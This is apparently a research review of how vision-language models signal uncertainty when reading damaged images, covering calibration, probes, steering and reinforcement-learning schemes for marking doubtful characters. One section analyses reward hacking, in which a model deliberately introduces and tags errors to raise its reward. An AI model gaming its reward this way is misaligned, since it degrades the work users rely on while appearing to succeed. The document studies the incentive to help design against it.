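This error rose steadily with damage on the difficult questions, for every model and every kind of damage, but on the ordinary questions it rose clearly only with noise. The models did worst on the counting questions, where they had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. In most cases fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it, even where the model's single best guess was close.

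GPT-4 Vision declined more blurred images than the other two models and had the lowest calibration error. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which excluded refusals. A model that declines images it would have got wrong improves its score even if its stated confidence is no more accurate on the rest. Those refusals are still useful to the person relying on the model. But they can't fully explain the difference in calibration, because all three models refused noisy versions of the ordinary photographs about equally often and their calibration still differed.

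Each condition had 29 or 36 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by about three percentage points. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the three models.

### Reading the token probabilities

Token probability is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. It costs nothing extra to compute, but the user needs an open model or a service that returns the numbers. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared it with stated confidence on the same answers. The score is a plain average over the T tokens of the answer:

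token confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four dish names to choose from. Ferdous applied six kinds of damage meant to imitate phone photographs, each at three levels, which gave 19 conditions including the clean originals. Two open models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, were tested on every photograph in every condition, for a total of 3,800 predictions.

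Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its token probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones at an AUROC above 0.9.

| Condition (Qwen2-VL-2B) | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
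| Shrunk to 15% and enlarged | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On clean photographs the model made one mistake, so the 0.92 in the table means only that about 92% of the correct answers had a higher token probability than that one wrong answer. Ferdous names four conditions in which the difference between the signals is statistically robust, but the model made only one error in at least three of them. The rows with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence. Token probability is the better signal there too, and for motion blur, shrinking and moderate darkness the 95% intervals of the two signals do not overlap.

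Neither signal gave much warning in severe darkness. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what random choice would give, while average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and average token probability by 0.06. Within that condition, both signals were poor at detecting wrong answers, though stated confidence was slightly better. Because the averages barely moved, a cut-off chosen on well-lit photographs would probably let most of the wrong answers through. AUROC cannot show this problem because it compares only answers from the same condition.

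SmolVLM usually did not state a confidence. In a pilot, the best of three prompts produced a usable number in one of five attempts. SmolVLM's token probabilities gave AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96, several of them too uncertain to distinguish from chance, and it too failed in severe darkness.

These tests are narrow. Choosing among four dishes is easier than reading a serial number, and the format gave the models no way to decline. Ferdous used one prompt per model and warns that the prompt may have caused part of Qwen2-VL-2B's near-constant 0.90. The tests also don't show whether the gap between the two signals persists in larger models.

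### Why calibration error hid the difference

On clean photographs, the calibration errors of Qwen2-VL-2B's two signals looked much the same, although one signal was useful and the other was not. A small invented example shows how this can happen. A model reads 100 prices and gets 90 right:

| Signal | Value for the 90 right answers | Value for the 10 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
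| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 1 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers it marks 0.90 are right, but it does not help find the ten wrong prices. Signal B finds all ten but has a higher calibration error. A model that is nearly always right and always reports 90% confidence will look well calibrated until its accuracy drops sharply. In the food test, calibration error was mostly between 0.02 and 0.12 for both stated confidence and token probability. It jumped only in severe darkness, to 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for token probability.

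Temperature scaling can repair calibration by adjusting all confidences with a single setting. Ferdous fitted that setting on clean photographs, where it cut the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, the same setting raised the error from 0.650 to 0.756. The model had been slightly underconfident on clean images, so the adjustment raised its confidence, including in darkness, where it was already far too high. Such rescaling also can't produce a useful ranking of answers when the model gives them all the same confidence.

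A user still needs calibration to interpret a particular number, for example to decide whether 0.8 is safe enough to accept. AUROC shows whether a cut-off is worth choosing at all.

### Token probability on text

When a model transcribes a page, averaging token probabilities can hide a doubtful character, a problem that does not arise when it names a dish. Suppose a line has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and one doubtful digit with 0.40. The average is 0.93, which looks safe. Using the lowest probability in each field, such as the total or the surname, would keep the warning.

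The other difficulty is the language prior, which can make a token highly probable even if its pixels are a smear. To separate the prior from the pixels, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared each token's probability with and without the image, a measure they call image gain:

image gain = log P(token | image, text so far) − log P(token | text so far)

A gain near zero means that the model would have written the token even without the image. Computing the gain requires a second run without the image, and the researchers could do this for only three of their five models. The gain would work unevenly as a warning of invented words. In Arabic, wrong whole words had a lower median gain than visual mix-ups in all three models, but in Greek the models differed, as described earlier. A low gain also doesn't prove an error, because a word like "the" is predictable even when it is legible.

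In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested a related measure, how far a model's output probabilities shifted when they replaced each photograph with a black image. Across nine open models, the size of this shift predicted whether the original answer was right only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. Keeping only the half of the answers with the largest shifts raised accuracy by about 4 points on average.

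### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning first. That changes where the uncertainty appears. Researchers usually track it with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability at one step:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. *Don't Blink* (2026) describes a version that needs only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, then averages the entropy over either the final answer or the whole response.

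In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked four models the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. The table shows how well entropy separated false "yes" answers from true ones.

| Model | AUROC, entropy of the answer | AUROC, entropy of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 0.899 | none written |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 |
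| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B, when it reasoned | 0.602 | 0.608 |

In the Qwen model that reasons, the entropy of the answer became useless as a warning. This is probably because the model answers "yes" almost automatically once it has concluded in its reasoning that there is a chair, so the answer step no longer reflects any earlier doubt. Similarly, if a model concludes in its reasoning that the total on a smudged receipt looks like 14.99, its final answer could merely copy that figure. GLM's answers kept much of their signal, so the effect depends on how developers trained the model.

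The reasoning itself is a weaker substitute. In a further trial of the Qwen model, the entropy of the reasoning predicted errors much better than the entropy of the answer on 97 free-form questions (0.733 against 0.467), but no better on 77 questions with numerical answers (0.676 against 0.682). The second result matters more here because totals and dates are numerical. The length of the reasoning is another signal, and measuring it requires no probabilities. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors, but Singal found that a length limit chosen on one test did not carry over to another.

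Singal also tested the signals as a way to filter out wrong answers. The reasoning Qwen model was right on 71.0% of questions, with unclear replies counted as wrong. Setting those replies aside raised accuracy to 91.1%, and also dropping the fifth with the longest reasoning raised it to 93.8%, with 62.7% of questions still answered. The version that doesn't reason, filtered by the entropy of its answers, reached 96.7% at almost the same coverage. On these simple questions, the model without reasoning gave better answers and a better warning of errors. The comparison rests on 34 to 51 false "yes" answers per model, and only 17 for InternVL3's row. All runs used the most probable token at every step, and random sampling might restore some of the lost signal.

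### Training a probe to find reading errors

With an open model, a developer can examine not only the output but also the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to catch mistakes in reading text. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B on reading questions with known answers and recorded the hidden states at every layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small network that predicts from these averages whether the answer is right. They then picked the five layers whose probes did best on separate questions and combined the probes' predictions by vote.

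The tests covered documents, charts, text in photographs and text in video. The table shows abstention accuracy, the share of items on which a method either passed a right answer or held back a wrong one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 43% | 50% |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 60% | 46% |
| Token probability | 67% | 66% |
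| Agreement with five sampled answers | 65% | 71% |
| Model trained to judge answers | 72% | 67% |
| Probes on hidden states | 75% | 73% |

Prompting did badly because the models hardly ever declined to answer, even when the prompt invited them to. Only about 43% of Qwen's answers under that prompt were right, so a system that declined every question would have scored roughly 57%. That figure is a better baseline than 50% for judging the other rows.

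Yao and colleagues report a gain of 7.6% over the best baseline, but in the averages above, the probes beat the best alternative by only about 3 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. On HierText, the test closest to plain reading of signs and documents in photographs, other methods beat the probes. For Qwen, a model trained as a judge scored 75% against the probes' 71%, and for Gemma, agreement among samples scored 77% against the probes' 72%.

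The most useful layers were in the middle of the network on three of the four tests. The researchers see this as support for earlier findings that later training distorts the confidence signal near the output. If they are right, the distortion would help explain why a probe can find a warning that neither the words nor the token probabilities contain.

Probes also generalized poorly. When Yao and colleagues trained them on one test and used them on the others, abstention accuracy averaged about 61% for both models. Agreement among samples, with its cut-off also set on one test and applied to the others, averaged 65% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. The probes' accuracy depended heavily on their training data. Qwen probes trained on charts, maps and web pages scored only 54% on the other tests, while those trained on OCRBench v2, the broadest test, scored 67% and beat agreement among samples.

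The researchers also altered HierText by covering text with white boxes, adding noise, asking about text that wasn't there, or starting the model's answer with words such as "I'm not sure". Probes trained on the original items averaged 82.5% on these. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes detect uncertainty in general. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the altered questions the models got wrong, since a probe that flags every answer does well when most answers are wrong. A probe that reads the answer's token states might also react to the words "I'm not sure" themselves.

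Agreement among samples is therefore a strong alternative. It needs only several runs of the same request, so it works with commercial models. However, the language prior can produce misleading agreement. If the context strongly suggests 14.99, all five samples may give that number.

### A direction for unanswerable questions

A probe can also look for missing evidence before the model has written anything. He and Chen did this with the VAD-R photographs and a simpler tool than a trained network. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged it separately over answerable and unanswerable training questions, and took the line between the two averages as the "answerability direction". The score of a new question is its position along that line:

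z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is the new hidden state, c is the midpoint between the two averages, d is the direction scaled to length 1, and σ is the spread of the training scores. A positive score means the question falls on the answerable side.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score at layer 31 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model received the plain question. The direction used for the score came from a different prompt, which asked whether the question could be answered from the image. States recorded under that prompt reached 0.92. The model's internal states therefore held much the same information whether or not the prompt asked for it, although the model declined only 13% of unanswerable plain questions.

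The 0.90 comes from one layer and a development set of 326 questions, so it may be too high. VAD-R is better protected than most such tests against wording that gives away the answer, but relatively few of its questions concern illegible text. Nobody has shown that the same direction would respond to one smeared digit on an otherwise sharp page.

### Steering a model toward abstention

If activations contain such a direction, a developer can try shifting them along it. Hasanov and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They gave LLaVA 1.6, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. They made some questions unanswerable by swapping the picture, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or deleting the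 right option. Using only the cases that the model had handled correctly, they looked for features that were more active when it declined to answer and features that were more active when it answered.

They selected three features of each kind. While the model processes the image and question, before it writes, the method changes its activations at a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + g × α × (declining features − answering features)

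The strength α is fixed in advance. The gate g ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger when the declining features are already active, which should keep the model from declining questions it can answer. The model's weights do not change.

| Method, on UNK-VQA | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% |
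| Second pass asking if the answer is true | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Steering with sparse features | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Steering caught 17 more of every 100 unanswerable questions but lost 6 correct answers per 100 answerable questions. That is the best balance in the table, though only slightly better than steering without the autoencoder. It looks less attractive on realistic work, where unanswerable questions are rarer. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 requests were unanswerable, steering would catch about 3 more of the 20 and lose about 59 correct answers.

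The benefit also depended on why a question was unanswerable. On MM-UPD, when the picture didn't fit the question, steering raised paired accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%, above every uncertainty baseline. When the correct option was missing, steering reached 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for a simple cut-off on token probability. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal governs abstention. The examples they used to pick the features included no illegible content, so steering may not help with it.

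### Does the model "know" that it cannot see?

Probe results like these show that a researcher can predict from a model's activations whether its answer is wrong or evidence is missing. The model may not use that information when it answers. Such results have led researchers to write that models "know" these things, which is a stronger claim than the probes support.

Hong and Quan's probes distinguished a black image from a real photograph with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. Yet the share of black images for which the models invented an answer ranged from 1.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 99.4% for Molmo2-4B, so probe accuracy did not predict whether a model would admit the problem. Hong and Quan claim only that the activations register the missing image, and a black frame is far easier to detect than a blurred surname. Earlier versions of their paper overstated how often a model registered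 the blank image and invented an answer anyway. They reported 75.9% of cases, but had counted many plain refusals as inventions, and the corrected figure is 28.1%.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested whether models that answer wrongly have the right answer inside them. They trained probes to detect the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and estimate that the necessary evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because a probe can guess from other cues, they also checked how often it still detected evidence after they had made the object harder to see. Correcting for this gives lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, assuming that the probe's behaviour on altered images is a fair guide to its mistakes on ordinary ones. Directing more of the model's attention to the object corrected errors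 twice as often when the probe had detected evidence as when it had not, which suggests that some of the evidence was usable.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from yes-or-no questions about objects. In 68% to 91% of errors, depending on the model, the right answer ranked first at some middle layer. Zhang then used activation patching, copying activations from a correctly answered question with the opposite answer into the failing one. If the middle layers determined the output, this should have flipped the answer. It did so in none of 50 pairs for one model, none of 44 for another, and at most one of 50 for the third.

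The 68% to 91% may reflect a bias towards "yes" in the middle layers, whatever the picture shows, rather than hidden knowledge. A middle layer had ranked the correct answer first in at least 95% of cases where the model wrongly said "no", but in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes".

The failed patches are also inconclusive, because Zhang replaced activations at only one token position at a time, and an image occupies many. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaced them at every position in nine models and changed 60% to 84% of outputs, but replacing only the text positions changed 0% to 2%. In *From Perception to Integration* (2026), swapping the states of all the image tokens between two pictures moved answers toward the other picture's in early and middle layers, and less consistently near the last layer. Models evidently use much of the information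 in their image tokens, but none of these experiments tested whether they use a signal that part of an image is unreadable.

Steering comes closer, because it changes what the model does. But steering LLaVA toward "Unanswerable" also made it answer fewer questions correctly, which we would expect if the features partly encoded a general tendency to decline.

A probe may also have learned patterns specific to its dataset. He and Chen could predict the labels in one part of MM-UPD almost perfectly from the wording alone, and the weak transfer in the scene-text study also suggests this problem. A developer can check for it by testing the probe on kinds of damage it wasn't trained on, and on paired copies of an image blurred in different places, like the two damaged receipts described earlier.

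A warning system can use a signal that the model itself doesn't use, as long as the signal predicts errors on the images users actually send. Whether the model uses the signal matters a great deal if the goal is to make the model itself admit that it can't read something. For that goal, a high AUROC shows only that the model may have a usable signal.

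## Training a model to mark the characters it cannot read

A probe's warning is separate from the model's output, so someone reading only the transcription does not see it. Two research groups have trained models to put the warning in the text itself, by keeping what is legible and marking what is doubtful. Both use the same kind of training. He et al., at ByteDance, train their model to mark characters that a person could not make out, whereas *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan, Lin et al., 2026) trains its model to mark words that it has probably got wrong.

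### How GRPO works

Both groups start with supervised examples and then use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

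Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Older methods such as PPO need a second network to estimate how good an answer to expect, and GRPO uses the group's average instead. The quantity that training maximises is the average, over the group, of

(new probability of the answer / old probability) × advantage − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen copy of its starting point, and β sets how much drifting costs.

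Suppose a nutrition label gives 5□.1g of carbohydrate, where □ stands for a digit that nobody can read, and the model writes four answers (the rewards are invented):

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5□.1g | 1.0 | +1.67 |
| 54.1g | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| 59.1g | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| "I can't read this label" | 0.2 | −1.00 |

The marked answer becomes more likely, and the outright refusal is penalized most because it omits four legible characters. But if all four answers had been unmarked guesses with a reward of 0.4, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. This method therefore can't teach marking to a model that never marks a character, so both teams first show the model examples.

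Larger groups of sampled answers are more likely to include a rare good one. *LightOnOCR* (2026), which describes a one-billion-parameter text-reading model, reports sampling 28 transcriptions per prompt.

### Marking what a person could not read

He and colleagues built a test called KIE-HVQA, with 2,000 training items and 400 test items. Each item asks for one detail from a damaged identity card, receipt, invoice or similar document. The images come from OCRBench, a text-reading test; WildReceipt, a collection of photographed receipts; and a set of 200 invented cards and documents made with GPT-4o's image generator.

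For the OCRBench images, software locates each character of the answer and damages some of them at random. According to the conference version of the paper, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B then classify each damaged character, cropped from the page, as visible or not, and a human expert settles disagreements. The answer key is meant to reflect what a person can read, but no person checked the characters on which the two models agreed, and GPT-4o is also one of the models being tested.

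The key sorts characters into three classes. The model should copy legible characters, copy but flag those that are damaged but recognisable, and leave out those that nobody could recognise. With parentheses for flagged characters and □ for missing ones, some of the published examples look like this:

| Question | Answer key | Qwen2.5-VL, before training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a guest's drink | $□.00 | $5.00 |
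| Sodium in one cup | □5mg | 15mg |
| Name on a card | (E)mi□□ | Emily |
| Issue date of a visa | 2025-(0)2-01 | 2025-02-01 |

The last answer gets every character right but still loses marks because it doesn't flag the damaged zero. GPT-4o makes the same kind of mistake in one of the paper's two opening examples, where it correctly reads a sodium value as 224mg but doesn't flag the middle digit. KIE-HVQA therefore tests both whether a model invents characters and whether it reports damage to characters it can still read.

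The reward follows the same three classes. He and colleagues illustrate it with the word "Beautiful", in which six letters are clear (B, a, u, f, u and l), the "e" is partly covered, and the "t" and "i" are gone. The ideal answer is B(e)au□□ful. A program extracts the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text from the model's answer, and compares each with the key:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer one)

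In the final text, the recognisable "e" goes back in and a blank replaces the lost letters. If a model writes "Beautiful" with no marks, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Part | Answer key | Model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear characters | Bauful | Beautiful | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 |
| Unclear characters | e | none | 0 |
| Final text | Beau□□ful | Beautiful | 1 − 2/9 = 0.78 |

The reward is a weighted sum of the three similarities, minus a penalty for wrong counts, apparently of the characters in each class (here six, one and two). With equal weights, the unmarked answer gets 0.48 before the penalty, and the marked answer gets 1. The model deliberately gets about half the reward for writing what is almost certainly the right word, because the aim is to stop it relying on the language prior. Too much caution is also a problem, because if the model blanked out the "e" as well, its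 final text would lack a letter that a person could read.

The blank in the final text could cause other programs to misread it. On the nutrition label, the final text is "5 .1g". Many programs strip spaces before they parse a number, so they would store 5.1 grams, even though the hidden digit makes the true value at least 50. Software that uses such a model should therefore read the marked version and treat any field with a missing character as incomplete.

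### Teaching the marks

Before reinforcement learning, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples that include reasoning about the damage. They made word images in random fonts with different degrees of damage and used TextOCR, a set of photographs with labelled text, to locate individual characters. GPT-4o described each image, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can't process images, wrote the reasoning from that description. The examples may therefore teach the model to write convincing remarks about blur that R1 never saw. Only the answer key ties the marks to the pixels, both in these examples and in the reward.

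Supervised training took about four hours and GRPO several more. The GRPO data included more of TextOCR, part of WildReceipt and two collections of forms.

The table gives the paper's average results across the three sources. Each number is a similarity in percent, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of answers contained nothing invented.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
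|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.92 | 21.63 | 26.22 | 24.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.83 | 9.03 | 7.68 | 8.18 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13.11 | 19.75 | 12.98 | 15.28 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.09 | 8.59 | 6.43 | 7.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-"8B" | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |
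| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |
| Trained 7B model, supervised only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| **Trained 7B model, supervised + GRPO** | **55.45** | **61.34** | **57.35** | **58.05** |

The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 points, the figure He and colleagues give in their abstract. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best competitor, by 23 points. All the commercial models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the table is weak evidence about their successors.

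Even for those models, the gap probably overstates the difference in honesty. GPT-4o scored only 23% on clear characters, but in the same paper it answered 163 of 200 questions of the same kind about ordinary documents. It could probably read the clear characters and lost points for answering in the wrong form, because every damaged character in an unmarked answer is counted as a clear one. The trained model had practised using the marks, and its reward was built from the same similarities as the test score.

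The lead also varies with the source of the images. The lead over Gemini was 8 points on the OCRBench questions, 13 on the cards and 31 on the receipts. Based on the separate scores, receipts account for about 60% of the weight in the overall average, and they come from the same collection as some of the GRPO training data. Eight to thirteen points may therefore be a better estimate of the lead on unfamiliar documents.

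The table seems to contain copying errors too. The rows for Qwen2.5-VL "8B" and 72B are identical, here and in all the separate scores, and Qwen2.5-VL has no 8B version. InternVL3-8B and 78B have identical scores on cards. Gemini's final-text score on cards equals Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to two decimals, although its other two card scores are 12 and 21 points higher. The Qwen duplication matters most because the "8B" row should show the 7B model's score before training. If the numbers belong to the 7B model, supervised training added about 31 points and GRPO another 6, but if they belong to the 72B model, the paper gives no starting score.

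### What the reward contributed

He et al. repeated the GRPO stage without parts of the reward. Their results are more informative when compared with the supervised model's scores.

| Training | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 |
| GRPO, reward for clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 |
| GRPO, reward for final text only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
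| GRPO, full reward | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 |

The model rewarded only for clear characters scored 13 points lower on unclear ones than the supervised model did. If every run started from the supervised model, reinforcement learning had undone part of what the examples taught. For images, this is about the closest thing to direct evidence that rewarding only correct readable text makes a model less likely to report damage. The full reward did best in every column, including on clear characters.

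Training hardly changed the model's ability to read ordinary text. On three parts of OCRBench with 200 questions each, covering text in photographs, documents and key details, the original 7B model answered 181, 181 and 182 correctly, and the trained one 180, 179 and 183. If the trained model had started marking characters in undamaged words as unreadable, its total would probably have dropped by much more than two questions out of 600.

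### Marking what the model gets wrong

Guan and colleagues' model transcribes everything, including its guesses, and puts a pair of tags around any text it predicts is unreliable. If a receipt's total is 14.90 and the model reads 14.99, it should write "Total {14.99}", with braces standing in for the tags. The tags mark unreliable readings rather than illegible characters, so if the model works out a blurred word correctly from context, it should leave the word untagged.

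The headline score comes from the abstract, and the rules, the reward and the remaining results come from a detailed summary, Paper Notes' *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*. The researchers ran an existing model on damaged pages, lined up each transcription with the correct text, and put tags around the errors. Where the model had left text out, they tagged the nearest word. They then trained the model on about 48,000 pairs of images and transcriptions, with some correct, untagged transcriptions mixed in so that it wouldn't just learn to repeat its errors.

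In use, the model has to tag wrong answers. Tagging the correct text in the training data would have been simpler, but the tagged examples would then have been right answers.

Supervised training is weak here because it grades one token at a time. It penalizes a tag that opens one word early even if the result is useful, and it counts a missing closing tag as only one wrong token even though that error can spoil the whole line. GRPO scores the finished transcription, so the researchers used it for the main training stage, on 107,520 images.

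Scoring the tags requires three counts: wrong words inside tags, right words inside tags, and wrong words outside them.

precision = wrong words inside / all words inside

recall = wrong words inside / all wrong words

The reward combines them in a score F that can favour one over the other:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

This β, which is unrelated to the one in GRPO, gives the ordinary F1 when set to 1. Guan and colleagues set it to 0.5, which favours precision. Text the model omitted counts as inside if it would have been next to a tag.

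### Why a model might make errors on purpose

A reward for tagging errors gives the model a reason to make errors it can tag. Guan and colleagues try to prevent this with the form of the reward:

R = max(0, (1 − e) + λ·η·e·F)

Here e is the transcription's error rate, measured in edits, and λ is set to 0.9. The factor η is normally 1 but drops to one half when the lengths of the output and the correct text differ by a ratio of more than 1.3.

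Apart from the floor at zero, the formula is the same as 1 − e(1 − λ·η·F). An error receives the full penalty if the tagging is useless, and useful tagging reduces that penalty, by at most 90% when λ = 0.9.

| Error rate e | Tagging score F | Reward, λ = 0.9 | Reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.685 | 0.923 | 0.937 |
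| 0.2 | 1 | 0.980 | 1 |

With perfect tagging and λ = 0.9, raising the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the reward from 0.99 to 0.98. At λ = 1, errors do not lower the reward as long as the model tags them all.

The protection is weaker than it looks because an extra error can raise F, and with it the reward. Paper Notes concludes that an extra error always lowers the reward, even if the model labels it perfectly. That is true of the highest reward available at each error rate, and when F stays the same, but not in every case. As the table shows, a page with 20% errors and decent tags earns 0.923, while a page with half as many errors and no tags earns 0.900. GRPO would also magnify that gap, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of just those two transcriptions, the advantages would be +1 and −1.

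Even a model that already tags well can raise its reward by deliberately misspelling correct words it has tagged. Suppose a model transcribes 100 words, gets 10 wrong, and tags those 10 along with 5 that are right. Precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F is 0.71, so the reward is 0.964. If the model now misspells those 5 correct words, the error rate rises to 0.15, but F becomes 1 and the reward rises to 0.985.

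The results suggest that the model mostly didn't learn this trick during training. With λ = 0.9, it got 83.9% of words right, almost the same as the 84.0% for a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that used entropy instead of tags. With λ = 1, accuracy fell to 76.7% while the tag F1 rose to 0.811, the best in the study. Ranking the models by F1 alone would therefore have put the one that made errors in order to tag them first.

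The factor η discourages the model from skipping text. Because omitted text next to a tag counts as tagged, a model could transcribe the easy half of a page perfectly, add one pair of tags and stop. Its error rate would be 0.5 and its F would be 1, which would give a reward of 0.95 if η stayed at 1. An attempt at the whole page with 16% errors and F = 0.685 earns 0.939. Halving η cuts the reward for skipping to 0.725. Removing this safeguard made outputs shorter and reduced accuracy to 78.2%. A model can still leave out less than about 23% of a page without penalty.

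### Results on Blur-OCR

Guan and colleagues tested their models on Blur-OCR, a set of 2,048 page images made from Project Gutenberg books. Software had damaged the pages with noise, blur, low resolution, background textures and covered patches.

| System | Tag F1, by word | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
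| MinerU 2.5 (document model) | none given | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, trained to tag | 0.622 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to tag | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The commercial models had not been trained to use these tags on these kinds of damage, so their low scores mainly show that they don't locate their own errors without training. Entropy and the ensemble are stronger baselines, and tagging beat both by a wide margin. Tagging also needs only one model and one run, while the ensemble needs five.

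The 7B model's recall was 0.620, which with an F1 of 0.685 implies a precision of about 0.77. On 1,000 words from pages like these, it would get roughly 161 wrong. It would tag about 100 of those errors and about 30 correct words, leaving 61 errors among the 870 untagged words. About one untagged word in 14 would be wrong, compared with one in six overall. The tags are a good guide to where to look first, but an untagged name or amount on a badly damaged page still needs checking.

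The reward partly explains the missed errors. Tagging a word the model has already written raises the expected F only if the chance that the word is wrong exceeds roughly F / (1 + β²). At the reported precision and recall, F with β = 0.5 is 0.73, so the threshold is about 0.58. A model that followed this incentive exactly would not tag a word that had a 40% chance of being wrong, which may be acceptable in a novel but not in an invoice. Guan and colleagues also tried β = 1.2, which lowers the threshold, but precision collapsed and the tag F1 fell to 0.558.

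Paper Notes lists several other variants:

| Variant | Tag F1, by word | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.685 | 0.839 |
| No supervised start, reward by character | 0.009 | 0.735 |
| Random tags in the supervised start, reward by character | 0.298 | 0.752 |
| Start tagged by word, reward by character | 0.300 | 0.830 |
| β = 1.2 | 0.558 | 0.814 |
| λ = 1 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| η always 1 | 0.577 | 0.782 |

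Without supervised examples, the model barely used tags, as expected if nearly every group contained only untagged answers. It is less certain how much careful placement of the example tags helps. When the reward counted characters, placing tags around real errors led to nearly the same F1 as placing them at random, but much better accuracy. The full system changes both the examples, which tag individual characters, and the reward, which counts whole words. According to Paper Notes, tagging characters teaches the model tight boundaries, and counting words gives it credit more often during training.

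### What a mark tells the reader

A mark from He's model describes the page, and a tag from Guan's describes the transcription. The difference shows up on a damaged receipt.

| What is on the receipt | He and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Total" with an unreadable "a" | Tot□l | Total |
| A faint 7 that the model reads correctly | flag the 7 | no tag |
| A smeared phone digit that the model guesses wrongly | □ | tag the guess |
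| A smeared phone digit that the model guesses correctly by luck | □ | no tag |
| A sharp price that the model misreads | no mark | tag |

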